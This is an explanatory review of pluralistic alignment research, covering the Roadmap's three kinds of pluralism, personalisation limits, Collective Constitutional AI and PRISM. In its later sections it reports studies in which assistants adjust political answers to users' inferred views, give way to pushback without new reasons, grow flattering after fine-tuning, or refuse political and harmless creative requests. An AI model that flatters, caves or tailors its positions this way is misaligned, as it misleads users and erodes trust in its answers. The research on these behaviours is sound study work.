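# Should there be many AI models with different values? The views of pluralistic alignment researchers

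## Sorensen and colleagues: one model that can express many values

Pluralistic alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems serve people with different values. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Alignment means training or instructing such a model to behave in line with chosen human values or preferences. A developer usually starts from a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves.

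Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used alignment method. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well. This is a problem for pluralism because the reward model pools all the raters' marks, so RLHF fits the language model to an average preference. If 55 raters in 100 prefer a blunt answer and 45 prefer a gentle one, the reward model scores blunt answers slightly higher, and the score doesn't show that the raters were divided.

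An obvious remedy is to build several value-specific models, each trained to express the values of one group or outlook. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) reported building one, RightWingGPT, by fine-tuning an OpenAI model on a few hundred right-leaning answers, at a computing cost of less than $300. Rozado meant it as a demonstration, and warned that people would gravitate to whichever system expressed views like their own.

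So cost is hardly the obstacle to having many models. Sorensen and colleagues, whose paper gave pluralistic alignment its vocabulary, nonetheless focused on a single model that can express many values.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues wrote *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), or the Roadmap, for the machine-learning conference ICML. The Roadmap defines three ways in which "a single model or system" can be pluralistic. To see how much they differ, imagine a survey that asks whether the law should let terminally ill adults choose an assisted death. Sixty percent say yes, 30 percent say no, and 10 percent say yes only if a court approves each case.

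Under Overton pluralism, the model gives all the reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Someone who asks about assisted dying would get all three positions in one reply, with the reasons for each. The percentages matter mainly for deciding whether to include the least popular positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one way to find the window is to poll people and set a minimum level of support. A threshold of 15 percent would exclude the court-approval view.

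In steerable pluralism, the model receives the question and an attribute, which may be a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, and its answer has to follow from that attribute. The same model would answer no and give Catholic reasons if steered to Catholic moral teaching, and would answer yes if steered to a libertarian outlook. Neither answer uses the survey figures. This kind of pluralism competes most directly with value-specific models, because it also offers people an answer from their own point of view, but without a separate model for each of them.

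Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a chosen population does, so a thousand separate requests would produce about 600 yeses, 300 noes and 100 votes for court approval. This would be useful to researchers who want to pilot a survey or simulate a population. It is an odd property for a chatbot, because each person sees only one of those answers.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) turns that oddity into an objection to the whole framework. It argues that all three definitions apply to sets of responses, but individual users don't experience a set. A model could cover every view across its users and still give way to each of them as soon as they push back. The objection is strong against distributional pluralism. It is weaker against an Overton answer, which can show one reader the whole set, though the definition still covers only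 the reply and not what happens when the reader argues.

Sorensen and colleagues concede that one model may be unable to meet all three definitions at once, and they recommend different kinds of pluralism for different settings. A 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, still sorts the work by these three definitions. It also takes up whose judgments should define success, a question the Roadmap left fairly open.

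### The case for keeping one model steerable

The Roadmap's main criticism of existing models is that developers can align a model so heavily towards one attribute that nobody can steer it towards others, and it then fails people who do not share that attribute. The Roadmap cites earlier findings that many language models lean male, White, American, liberal and wealthy in outlook.

Sorensen and colleagues conclude from this that a general model should stay steerable, though a quick reader could take it as an argument for RightWingGPT, which Rozado built after finding that ChatGPT leaned left. Their complaint does not rule out value-specific models. A model that serves only one group does no harm to the others if they all have good models of their own, an arrangement the Roadmap does not discuss.

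When the Roadmap appeared, the claim that heavy alignment destroys steerability was plausible but mostly untested. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested it with questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as collectivism to individualism. The researchers fine-tuned copies of three models towards one end. Before this training, a plain instruction could steer the models to either end. As training went on, models given no instruction came to choose the trained side on nearly every question, and instructions to take the other side worked less and less.

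Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. The models also got worse at recognizing which of two answers expressed the opposing view. A little extra training on these recognition questions raised Llama 3.1 from near zero to above 90 percent on both recognition and steering, and the model mostly kept its trained default. That supports the Roadmap, at least for one dimension of value at a time. The findings also suggest a drawback of value-specific models, since a model trained hard on one outlook may explain the opposing one poorly, even to users who sincerely want to understand it.

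In the Roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also worry about algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same system, and they cite it as a reason for AI systems to reflect human diversity. If every employer in a city screens applicants with one model, an applicant whom the model misjudges will be rejected by all of them. But a flaw in a single steerable model would still reach everyone, whatever attribute they chose. Separate models look better on this point, provided that they really differ from one another.

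To encourage steerability, the authors propose what they call a trade-off steerable benchmark. Most benchmarks give a model one score on one objective. This one starts with several objectives and a set of weightings, each a different view of how much the objectives matter. The tester steers the model to each weighting, scores the result by that same weighting, and adds up the scores:

Σ f(M_f), summed over every weighting f in the set,

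where M_f is the model after steering to f. Take two objectives, helpfulness and caution, each marked out of ten, and three users who weight them 90/10, 50/50 and 10/90. A rigid model that always scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for caution earns 7.6, 6.0 and 4.4 from the three users, or 18.0 in all. A model that can move to 6.5 on both for the second user, and to 4 and 8 for the third, earns 7.6, 6.5 and 7.6, or 21.7. The rigid model pleased the first user just as well. It lost its points on the others.

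Sorensen and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of whether a single model can cover the whole range, but three specialised models behind one interface would get the same score of 21.7. They also admit that many philosophers would reject the exercise, because value pluralists often hold that some values cannot be traded off against each other at all.

### Models before and after alignment

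The Roadmap includes an experiment from 2024 on distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models and their aligned versions with human survey answers. The questions came from a 120-item personality test and from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national opinion surveys, from which they used 741 questions that both Americans and Japanese had answered. For each question, they averaged the probability the model gave each answer option over five prompts, then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one. The distance is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. A model that always said yes would be at a distance of 0.40 or 0.49 from the invented assisted-dying population, depending on the base of the logarithm.

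Alignment moved nearly every model's answers further from people's. The distance between Americans' answers and those of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.37 to 0.53. For Google's Gemma 7B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The authors advise caution about the GPT-3 comparison because OpenAI had withdrawn its original models and the authors could not confirm that one of the two models they compared was the aligned version of the other.

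Much of the change seems to be a narrowing of the spread of probabilities. The authors checked this by shuffling each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the spread but scrambles the opinions. For Llama 2 13B, the shuffled distances were 0.51 before alignment and 0.67 after, and this gap of 0.16 was the same as in the real data. So alignment may have concentrated nearly all the model's probability on one or two options more than it changed the model's opinions.

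The mathematics of RLHF makes that unsurprising. Dierking and colleagues set out the standard result for the best model under the usual RLHF objective:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base is the base model's probability of giving answer y to question x, r is the reward, and β sets how far the developer lets the model move from its base. Training this way can turn a slim majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. In the earlier example, raters preferred blunt answers to gentle ones by 55 to 45. A standard reward model sets the difference in reward between the two at the logarithm of those odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β at 10, the odds of a blunt answer rise more than sevenfold, so a model that began at even odds now gives one 88 percent of the time. With β at 20, the figure is 98 percent.

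Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argued that much of the apparent loss of variety after alignment is a change of form. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2, sampling five answers per question. The base model mostly said yes or no, and its answers varied from one sample to the next. The aligned model gave longer and more uniform answers, and far more of them presented both sides. Distributional pluralism therefore fell while Overton pluralism rose. This is arguably an improvement for a chatbot, but it does little for anyone who wants an answer from one chosen perspective.

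Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) later studied this in *Spectrum Tuning*. They collected more than 90 tasks, many of which require a model to predict one person's judgments from a few examples of that person's earlier ones. They compared base models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Instruction-tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The same models used examples well on ordinary capability tests, so the weakness was specific to steering. Instruction-tuned models also matched target distributions, most of them human, less closely than base models did in 20 of 21 comparisons.

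Their remedy, which gives the paper its title, is a different kind of fine-tuning. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's survey answers. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible outputs. As more outputs appear, it does best by shifting towards that person's answers. On unseen datasets, the resulting models matched the target distributions better than base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. They remained weaker than instruction-tuned models on general capability tests. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two goals may conflict so deeply that developers would need to specialise models and pick one for each use. This would mean having more than one model, but the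 models would differ in purpose rather than values.

Sorensen's 2025 dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports the same harm from instruction-tuning. Sorensen also used a program to infer written descriptions of people's values from their judgments, then clustered people by those descriptions. The clusters predicted people's judgments far better than demographic groups of the same size did, so anyone who built one model per age band or ethnic group would probably be grouping people by the wrong characteristics.

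The problem persists in newer models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared models with data from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and found that the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions widened over four generations of the Qwen family. Even so, models seem to retain their knowledge of human opinion after post-training. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), aligned models are usually better than base models at estimating how a population's answers divide when asked for the estimate directly.

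### An acceptable range

Sorensen and colleagues call for systems that people can align to many attributes, but only "within an acceptable range", and they name hate speech as something a developer may want to exclude. They admit that choosing the attributes involves subjectivity, or even arbitrariness, and compare this to the difficulty of deciding which answers are reasonable. The Roadmap does not say who should choose. It calls for further debate about the proper limits of customisation, which Kirk and colleagues take up for models that adapt to individual users. A company that offered value-specific models would face the same problem, since it would have to decide which ones to build or host.

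Stereotyping is a danger even within the range. A model steered to answer as "a Muslim" or "a rural voter" may produce a flat caricature of people who disagree among themselves. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem and reply that testers should examine attributes in combination, since an attribute can itself be a set of several. That helps somewhat, but when Binz and colleagues gave models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other details, where available, predictions of what that person did barely improved. Adding labels may only make the caricature more detailed. The value descriptions in Sorensen's dissertation seem a better reply, because they start from a person's own judgments.

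Overton pluralism risks false balance, in which a model presents a weak position as equal to a strong one. The Roadmap's definitions exclude settled questions from the Overton window, so the problem arises only with disputed ones. The Roadmap suggests that the model state how much support or certainty each answer has, but notes that models in 2024 were bad at this. The assisted-dying answer would then include its figures of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The results in *Emulate or Estimate?* make this remedy look more practical now than in 2024 for reporting popular support. But popularity is a poor substitute for evidence, and when a question has a large factual component, the reader needs to know about both.

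### Modular Pluralism

Sorensen also worked on a design that uses value-specific models without handing them to users. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, joined one large model to a pool of small "community" models. They made six of these by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, from news outlets and from social media. Whatever the user asks, each community model first writes a comment on it, and the large model then handles the comments in one of three ways:

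- For an Overton answer, it summarises all the comments in a single response.
- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and writes its response from that.
- For a distributional answer, it works out its answer probabilities once for each comment, and the system averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

The method increased coverage of the values relevant to a situation by 68.5 percent on average. On OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, ChatGPT had to pick the most common answer in a named group, and its accuracy rose from 53.1 to 56.4 percent with the method. The distance between model answers and national survey answers around the world fell by 14.9 percent on average. Simply telling the large model to reflect diverse values produced unstable gains, and the replies often followed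 an "on one hand, on the other" template.

One of their comparisons comes close to the choice between one model and many. A router sent each question to the single most fitting community model, rather than the whole pool, and passed only that model's comment to ChatGPT. Accuracy on OpinionQA dropped to 46.0 percent, below that of ChatGPT on its own. This shows that a specialised model can make a general one less accurate, but it is weak evidence against value-specific models, because the router chose by question and not by the perspective the user wanted, and the community models were small even for 2024.

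The design's best feature is probably how easy it is to extend. The default pool drew mainly on American and other Western sources. The researchers could add a model trained on text about Asian or African cultures without retraining the large model. Doing so reduced the distance from survey answers by 5.2 percent for Asia and 6.7 percent for Africa, and the fit for other regions held steady. However, the design requires extra computation for every question, and a hateful community could train its own model and add it. The researchers respond that whoever runs the system should make sure no community model serves a malicious purpose, which means the operator decides what range of values is acceptable.

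This is a middle course because separate models carry the separate values, while everyone still talks to the same large model. A conservative user therefore still sees views from the other community models. The large model also controls what reaches the user. On average, only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the final response, and about a third of its sentences came from none of them. Later work has moved back towards a single model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach one small model to produce the range of views directly, without community models or a separate step to merge their comments.

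## Kirk and colleagues: models that adapt to each user, within limits

The Roadmap called for debate about how far people should be able to customise a model. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) took up that question in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The same four researchers had posted a preprint on the subject in 2023, *Personalisation within bounds*, so limits were part of the idea from the start. They complain that alignment usually gives everyone the same defaults, which a few developers and typically fewer than 100 paid raters choose for hundreds of millions of people.

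Their alternative is personalised alignment, in which a model adapts its answers to the individual who is using it. Normally the probability of each next word depends only on the text so far. Personalised alignment adds the user:

p(w_t | w_<t, U_i)

Here w_t is the next word, w_<t is all the text before it, and U_i is user i. Suppose two people use the same words to ask whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. An ordinary model draws both answers from the same distribution. A personalised model could give more weight to family duty for one and to independence for the other. It might learn these priorities from ratings and stated preferences, or infer them from earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that users would approve of the result on reflection, especially when the model has only inferred what they want.

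### Adapting and selecting

Kirk and colleagues describe personalised alignment as "adaptive not selective". They contrast it with having users pick the ready-made model closest to their own community, and compare the two to a bespoke suit and one off the rack. In the formula, a set of value-specific models would be several distributions, p_1, p_2 and so on, none of which depends on the user. The user could only choose between them. Kirk and colleagues are therefore not arguing for many value-specific models.

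It is still relevant to them, because Kirk and colleagues add that a model fitted to one person shares many of its risks and benefits with models that small communities choose for themselves. That seems right, because if a model's only information about its user is that she is a conservative, adapting to her is much the same as giving her a conservative model. Adapting to her is also nearly the same as steerable pluralism, with the user as the attribute the model is steered toward.

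RightWingGPT and an adaptive model differ most in how visible their slants are. Anyone who installs RightWingGPT knows what it is for, and a critic can test it once and publish the results. An adaptive model may have as many slants as it has users, and it can acquire one that nobody asked for. Kirk and colleagues write that a model that infers a user's traits is more likely to profile people and invade their privacy, while one that learns from explicit ratings is more likely to reinforce their biases.

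### Benefits and the risks that come with them

Most of the paper is a taxonomy of benefits and risks, from efficiency to environmental harm. The authors pair benefits with risks because they think the two are often closely connected. They do not rank either by likelihood or severity. Three of the pairs concern values.

A model that respects its user's values may also reinforce their biases. When researchers asked WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, what a wedding looks like, it favoured Western and American customs. A model that knew its user was planning a Hindu wedding could do better. But if users reward answers they find agreeable, a model that adapts to them may give more of those answers, and they may see less of anything else. The model can also pick up the assumptions in a question and repeat them back, which researchers call sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues had to argue largely by analogy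 with social media and recommender systems. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since identified both problems in language models that have a user's profile or history. These models narrow the range of what they offer and agree too readily.

The second pair, representation and polarisation, concerns society rather than individuals. A single default has to favour somebody's values, whereas a model that adapts can serve both a socialist and a libertarian without ranking their values. But if models reinforce the biases of millions of people, society may become more polarised, as each group meets fewer of the other side's arguments and puts more trust in what its own side says. The paper's evidence comes from social networks and online news, which makes the worry reasonable but is a weak basis for predicting what personalised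 models will do. The first longer trials of these models have had mixed results. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. Repeated use had more effect than personalisation on how close they felt to the model and how useful and competent they found it, although personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The study did not cover politics, and five days is too short to show whether personalisation polarises people.

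Kirk and colleagues see personalisation as democratic because it lets users from many backgrounds shape a model's values directly, but it also gives that power to people with bad intentions. Someone could adapt a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk, and they cite GPT-4chan, a model that generated extremely toxic posts at scale. Others could use personal knowledge about a user for fraud or political persuasion. The evidence on persuasion is mixed. Of the earlier studies that Akbulut and colleagues review, one found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while another found that personalising political arguments made little difference compared with the model's size or how its developers had trained it.

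### Three tiers of limits

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of limits, each with a different decision-maker.

1. The law comes first. It forbids anyone to personalise a model towards, for example, child abuse material or incitement to genocide.
2. The organisation that provides the model comes next. It decides about behaviour that is lawful but poses risks to society or divides opinion, and it may do so on grounds of ethics, community norms, strategy or profit.
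3. The user decides the rest. This includes harmless matters such as reading level and style, and also any values that the first two tiers have left open.

A lower tier cannot override a higher one. A company may set stricter rules than the law does but not looser ones, and a user cannot allow what the company has prohibited.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that a rebellious or "anti-woke" model may be acceptable, while a racist or extremist one risks serious harm. The anti-woke model easily passes the first tier in most democracies. At the second tier, one developer might allow it, while another might permit only centrist politics, an example given in the paper. Users can have the model if the developer allows it.

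The racist model is harder to place. If it incites genocide, the law stops it. But much racist speech is lawful in the United States, though less is in Germany, and a model that stayed within the law would reach the second tier, as the anti-woke model did. Only the company's judgment would then separate them. The tiers determine who decides, but they don't account for the distinction the authors draw between the two models.

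This matters most for a lawful partisan model, which is also the most likely kind of value-specific model. The tiers contain no separate test for polarisation. A company may consider it but doesn't have to, and may base its decision partly on profit. The tiers also apply to one model at a time, whereas polarisation builds up over many models that each look harmless. Kirk and colleagues themselves say that individual effects become social ones when they accumulate. One company's refusal also has limited effect when its customers can go to a more permissive company or build their own model, as Rozado did.

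Kirk and colleagues deliberately leave the limits open. They regard setting them as a normative choice that is bound to be subjective and contentious, and compare it to balancing free speech against restrictions on dangerous speech. They also think it is hard to tell benefits from risks before anyone knows how, and how much, developers will personalise their models. They said they hoped to start the conversation while the technology was still young.

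They do sketch how several philosophers might approach it. Kant could support a private right to personalise for the sake of autonomy, so long as everyone could act on the same principle and it respected the dignity of others. Mill could allow whatever harms nobody else. Rawls might defend people's right to political representation in a model's answers, provided it did not threaten the stability of society, while Sandel and Habermas would ask whether private choices served the common good. Kirk and colleagues take the comparison no further, but a partisan model would divide these thinkers. Mill would probably allow it, since no single user's model harms anyone, and in practice the tiers are closest to his view. Rawls would have to ask what happens when everyone has one, and Sandel and Habermas could object even if society stayed stable.

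### Company rules on customisation

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for the second tier in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) stated that customisation and personalisation should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, the document's lowest. This rule applied to OpenAI's own consumer products. Subject to its usage policies, OpenAI encouraged businesses that build on its models to follow the rule but did not require them to. A partisan start-up could therefore have more freedom with an OpenAI model than a ChatGPT user has.

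In *our approach to localization*, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic life. This is the closest thing to a rule on social harm, but a partisan assistant that its users had freely chosen would not obviously break it.

OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI now sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. This is the layered arrangement Kirk and colleagues proposed, with an extra layer for developers. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that models can follow users' preferences more closely, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report in the German trade publication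 KIberblick. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document.

### What assistants do when they know a user's politics

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, September 2026) measured how far assistants already adapt their politics to the user. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the user first revealed a randomly assigned view in ordinary chat, then asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models judged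 whether each reply took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 meant illegal in all cases and 10 legal in all cases.

The models differed widely on abortion. GPT declined to take a position in only 7 percent of its answers, and its average score varied with the user's politics, from 8.4 for liberals to 4.8 for conservatives. Gemma declined every time. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Grok declined 85 percent of the time, but when it took a position, its average score fell from about 4 for strong liberals to almost 0 for strong conservatives. An audit that scored refusals as 5 would have made most of these models look centrist.

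On low-stakes questions, every model followed the user's view, telling pizza lovers and pizza purists what each liked to hear. Every model also condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser. On climate change, four models gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma kept to the scientific consensus but avoided taking a position in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user and 6.8 with strong sceptics. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both sides, whereas Grok 4.3 accommodates only conservatives.

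Developers evidently use their discretion in different ways, as Kirk and colleagues expected. But their scheme did not account for models adapting to users who never asked them to. Timoneda's scripted users never requested a conservative or liberal answer, and a real user could not have known that others were getting different answers. Timoneda notes that neither the December 2025 Model Spec nor Anthropic's published statement on political even-handedness covers a user whose politics the system has inferred. The October 2026 Spec comes closer, with guidance on how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to judge what people want.

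GPT and Claude were the judges in the audit and also among its subjects, although the main results held under either judge alone. Timoneda accessed the commercial models through their developers' programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, the 2026 critique of the Roadmap's three definitions, argues that this sort of adaptation is a loss even for users who enjoy it, because the model doesn't challenge them. It says that a model in conversation should present its view as one among several (scoping), point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones (signalling), and change its position only in response to reasons, never because the user insists (repair).

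A score combines the three. Each time a user presses without offering a new argument, the model's reply earns

S × G × R

where S and G are 1 if the reply scopes and signals and 0 if it does not. R is 1 for a principled revision or for holding firm with a justification, 0.5 for a mixed revision and 0 for caving in. The final score is the average over all such moments. Because the terms multiply, a model that politely lists other views and then gives in still scores nothing.

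The researchers tried this on 198 two-turn exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. Under pressure, Claude moved towards the user 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o 81 percent. Only 18 percent of Claude's revisions and 11 percent of GPT-4o's were principled, and their average scores were 0.21 and 0.14. The test was small, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and both models are now old. Coders also had to count ambiguous revisions as caving in, which can only lower the share of principled ones, although the paper calls its figures for principled repair upper bounds. The researchers also concede a deeper problem, which is that people from different traditions disagree about what counts as a good reason, so the score reflects somebody's values. Even with these limits, the results suggest that a model can become partisan during a conversation without anyone designing it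 to.

### Kirk's later position

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since tested personalisation on 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of individual preferences. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the standard model, and the second had a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned the third on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth to learn each person's own preferences as well.

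On a 100-point scale, people rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the standard one, and the pooled model, trained on a diverse crowd, 4.3 points above it. The model with the user's description did worse than the standard one, largely because its answers were shorter. These were small models, and the pooled one may have picked up some tailoring indirectly, since different people ask about different things. Still, the gap of about 1.5 points between individual tuning and pooled training weakens the case for a separate model for every user, at least if the aim is to please them.

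Kirk and colleagues also found reason to doubt that aim. Fine-tuning made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rewarded both traits. Participants were also much more comfortable with personalisation that learns from their explicit choices (average acceptability 74 out of 100) than with personalisation that infers things about them (53). But these models had learned to flatter from explicit ratings. Kirk and colleagues end by warning that training on such quick judgments may distort people's expectations of disagreement, deepen their emotional dependency and narrow the range of perspectives they meet. In 2024 Kirk had listed narrow information diets as a risk of personalisation. By 2026 the worry extended to any model trained on what people like in the moment, including a single model that everyone uses.

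## Whether people disagree enough to need different models

Value-specific and personalised models are worth the trouble only if people differ in how they want models to behave. The results of two projects that gathered data in 2023 seem to conflict on this. In one, about a thousand Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and mostly agreed. In the other, 1,500 people from around the world judged chatbots' answers, and even the most popular model usually lost to at least one other.

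### Rules by public vote

The vote was an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into AI. Anthropic trains its models with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to favour answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic had written its own constitution, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers had the public write another.

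The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes.

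The researchers moderated the statements down to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything a constitution could not bring about, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Polis then placed each participant on a two-dimensional map based on their votes and clustered people who were close together, which produced two opinion groups.

To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree:

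GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), taken over every opinion group g

Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200, and that 95 percent of the large group and 60 percent of the small one agree with a statement. Overall support is 88 percent, enough to win an ordinary vote. But the score multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which gives a small group something close to a veto. Here the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the effective threshold was 0.723, so the statement is left out.

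Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, and this determined the threshold. It is a demanding standard, since a statement with 85 percent support in both groups scores 0.7225 and just misses. The score also depends on the number of groups. Support of 90 percent in every group gives 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four. A country with four political camps would therefore get fewer shared rules from the same threshold, even if support within each camp were just as high.

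Some statements failed because few people liked them, including proposals that AI "should be an ordained minister" and that it "should have emotion". Others failed because they divided the two groups, such as the statements that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these for the starting set. The finished constitution has one principle favouring the common good and another favouring human autonomy, but it doesn't rank them. Many of the people who might want a value-specific model would want it because it ranks one above the other.

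### What the shared rules did to the model

To measure division, Huang and colleagues gave each statement a polarisation index:

PI = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

A statement that splits people evenly scores 1. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement gets when 85 percent agree, 10 percent disagree and 5 percent pass. The researchers took this as a sign that public participation might get past partisan divisions. That is a fair reading of the votes, but many of the statements were ones almost no one would oppose, such as that AI should be "reliable".

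About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and its principles more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The researchers then trained a Public model on the public's constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts.

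The Public model did worse on OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions. Its answers resembled those of every US political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less than the Standard model's did. Huang and colleagues think the principles about impartiality made the model refuse political questions more often, and a refusal doesn't match any group's survey answers. The Public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why it wasn't, while the Standard model declined to take a view. So these shared rules dealt with political disagreement largely by making the model avoid political questions, which is little use to a person who wants an answer from their own side.

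Shared rules can also affect matters of taste. One principle favours the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model wrote one.

### PRISM and the search for disagreement

The other project was PRISM, whose participants later returned for the test of personalised models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Most of them then took part in conversations with 21 models, 8,011 in total. The researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something that people in their community or country would dispute. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1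 to 100, and continued the conversation with the model whose answer they liked best.

Before the conversations, a survey asked people how much various qualities matter in a chatbot. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Sharing the user's values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Those ratings roughly followed a bell curve, so about two-thirds fell between 28 and 80. People therefore disagree about whether a chatbot needs to share their values, as well as about the values themselves. Someone who gave a rating of 20 has little use for a model that shares their values, even if their opinions are unusual.

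Kirk and colleagues next asked whether different people prefer different models. They treated the ratings as contests between pairs of models and ranked the models with a method related to PageRank, in which a win over a strong model counts for more. The rankings varied by location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The rankings also varied by type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided chat, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

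These shifts give some support to regional models, but some of the movement is noise, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Command, a model from Cohere, came first overall, in all three kinds of conversation and in most regions. Some of the differences in ratings also came from style, with longer answers scoring higher and refusals lower. But features like these explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores, and values, taste and chance could explain much of the rest. Values probably account for some of it, because people gave different ratings even when they had asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked nearly identical questions about whether God exists.

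### Who chooses the model

PRISM's last case study examines what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. Kirk and colleagues drew panels at random from their representative samples of Americans and Britons, treated the model each panel rated highest on average as its choice, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members from the whole sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all 45 and over.

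Small panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. In the US sample, all-male panels chose worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. All-white panels were more troubling, because they appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole while leaving non-white people worse off. A separate model for the minority would be meant to repair this kind of loss, which an average can hide completely.

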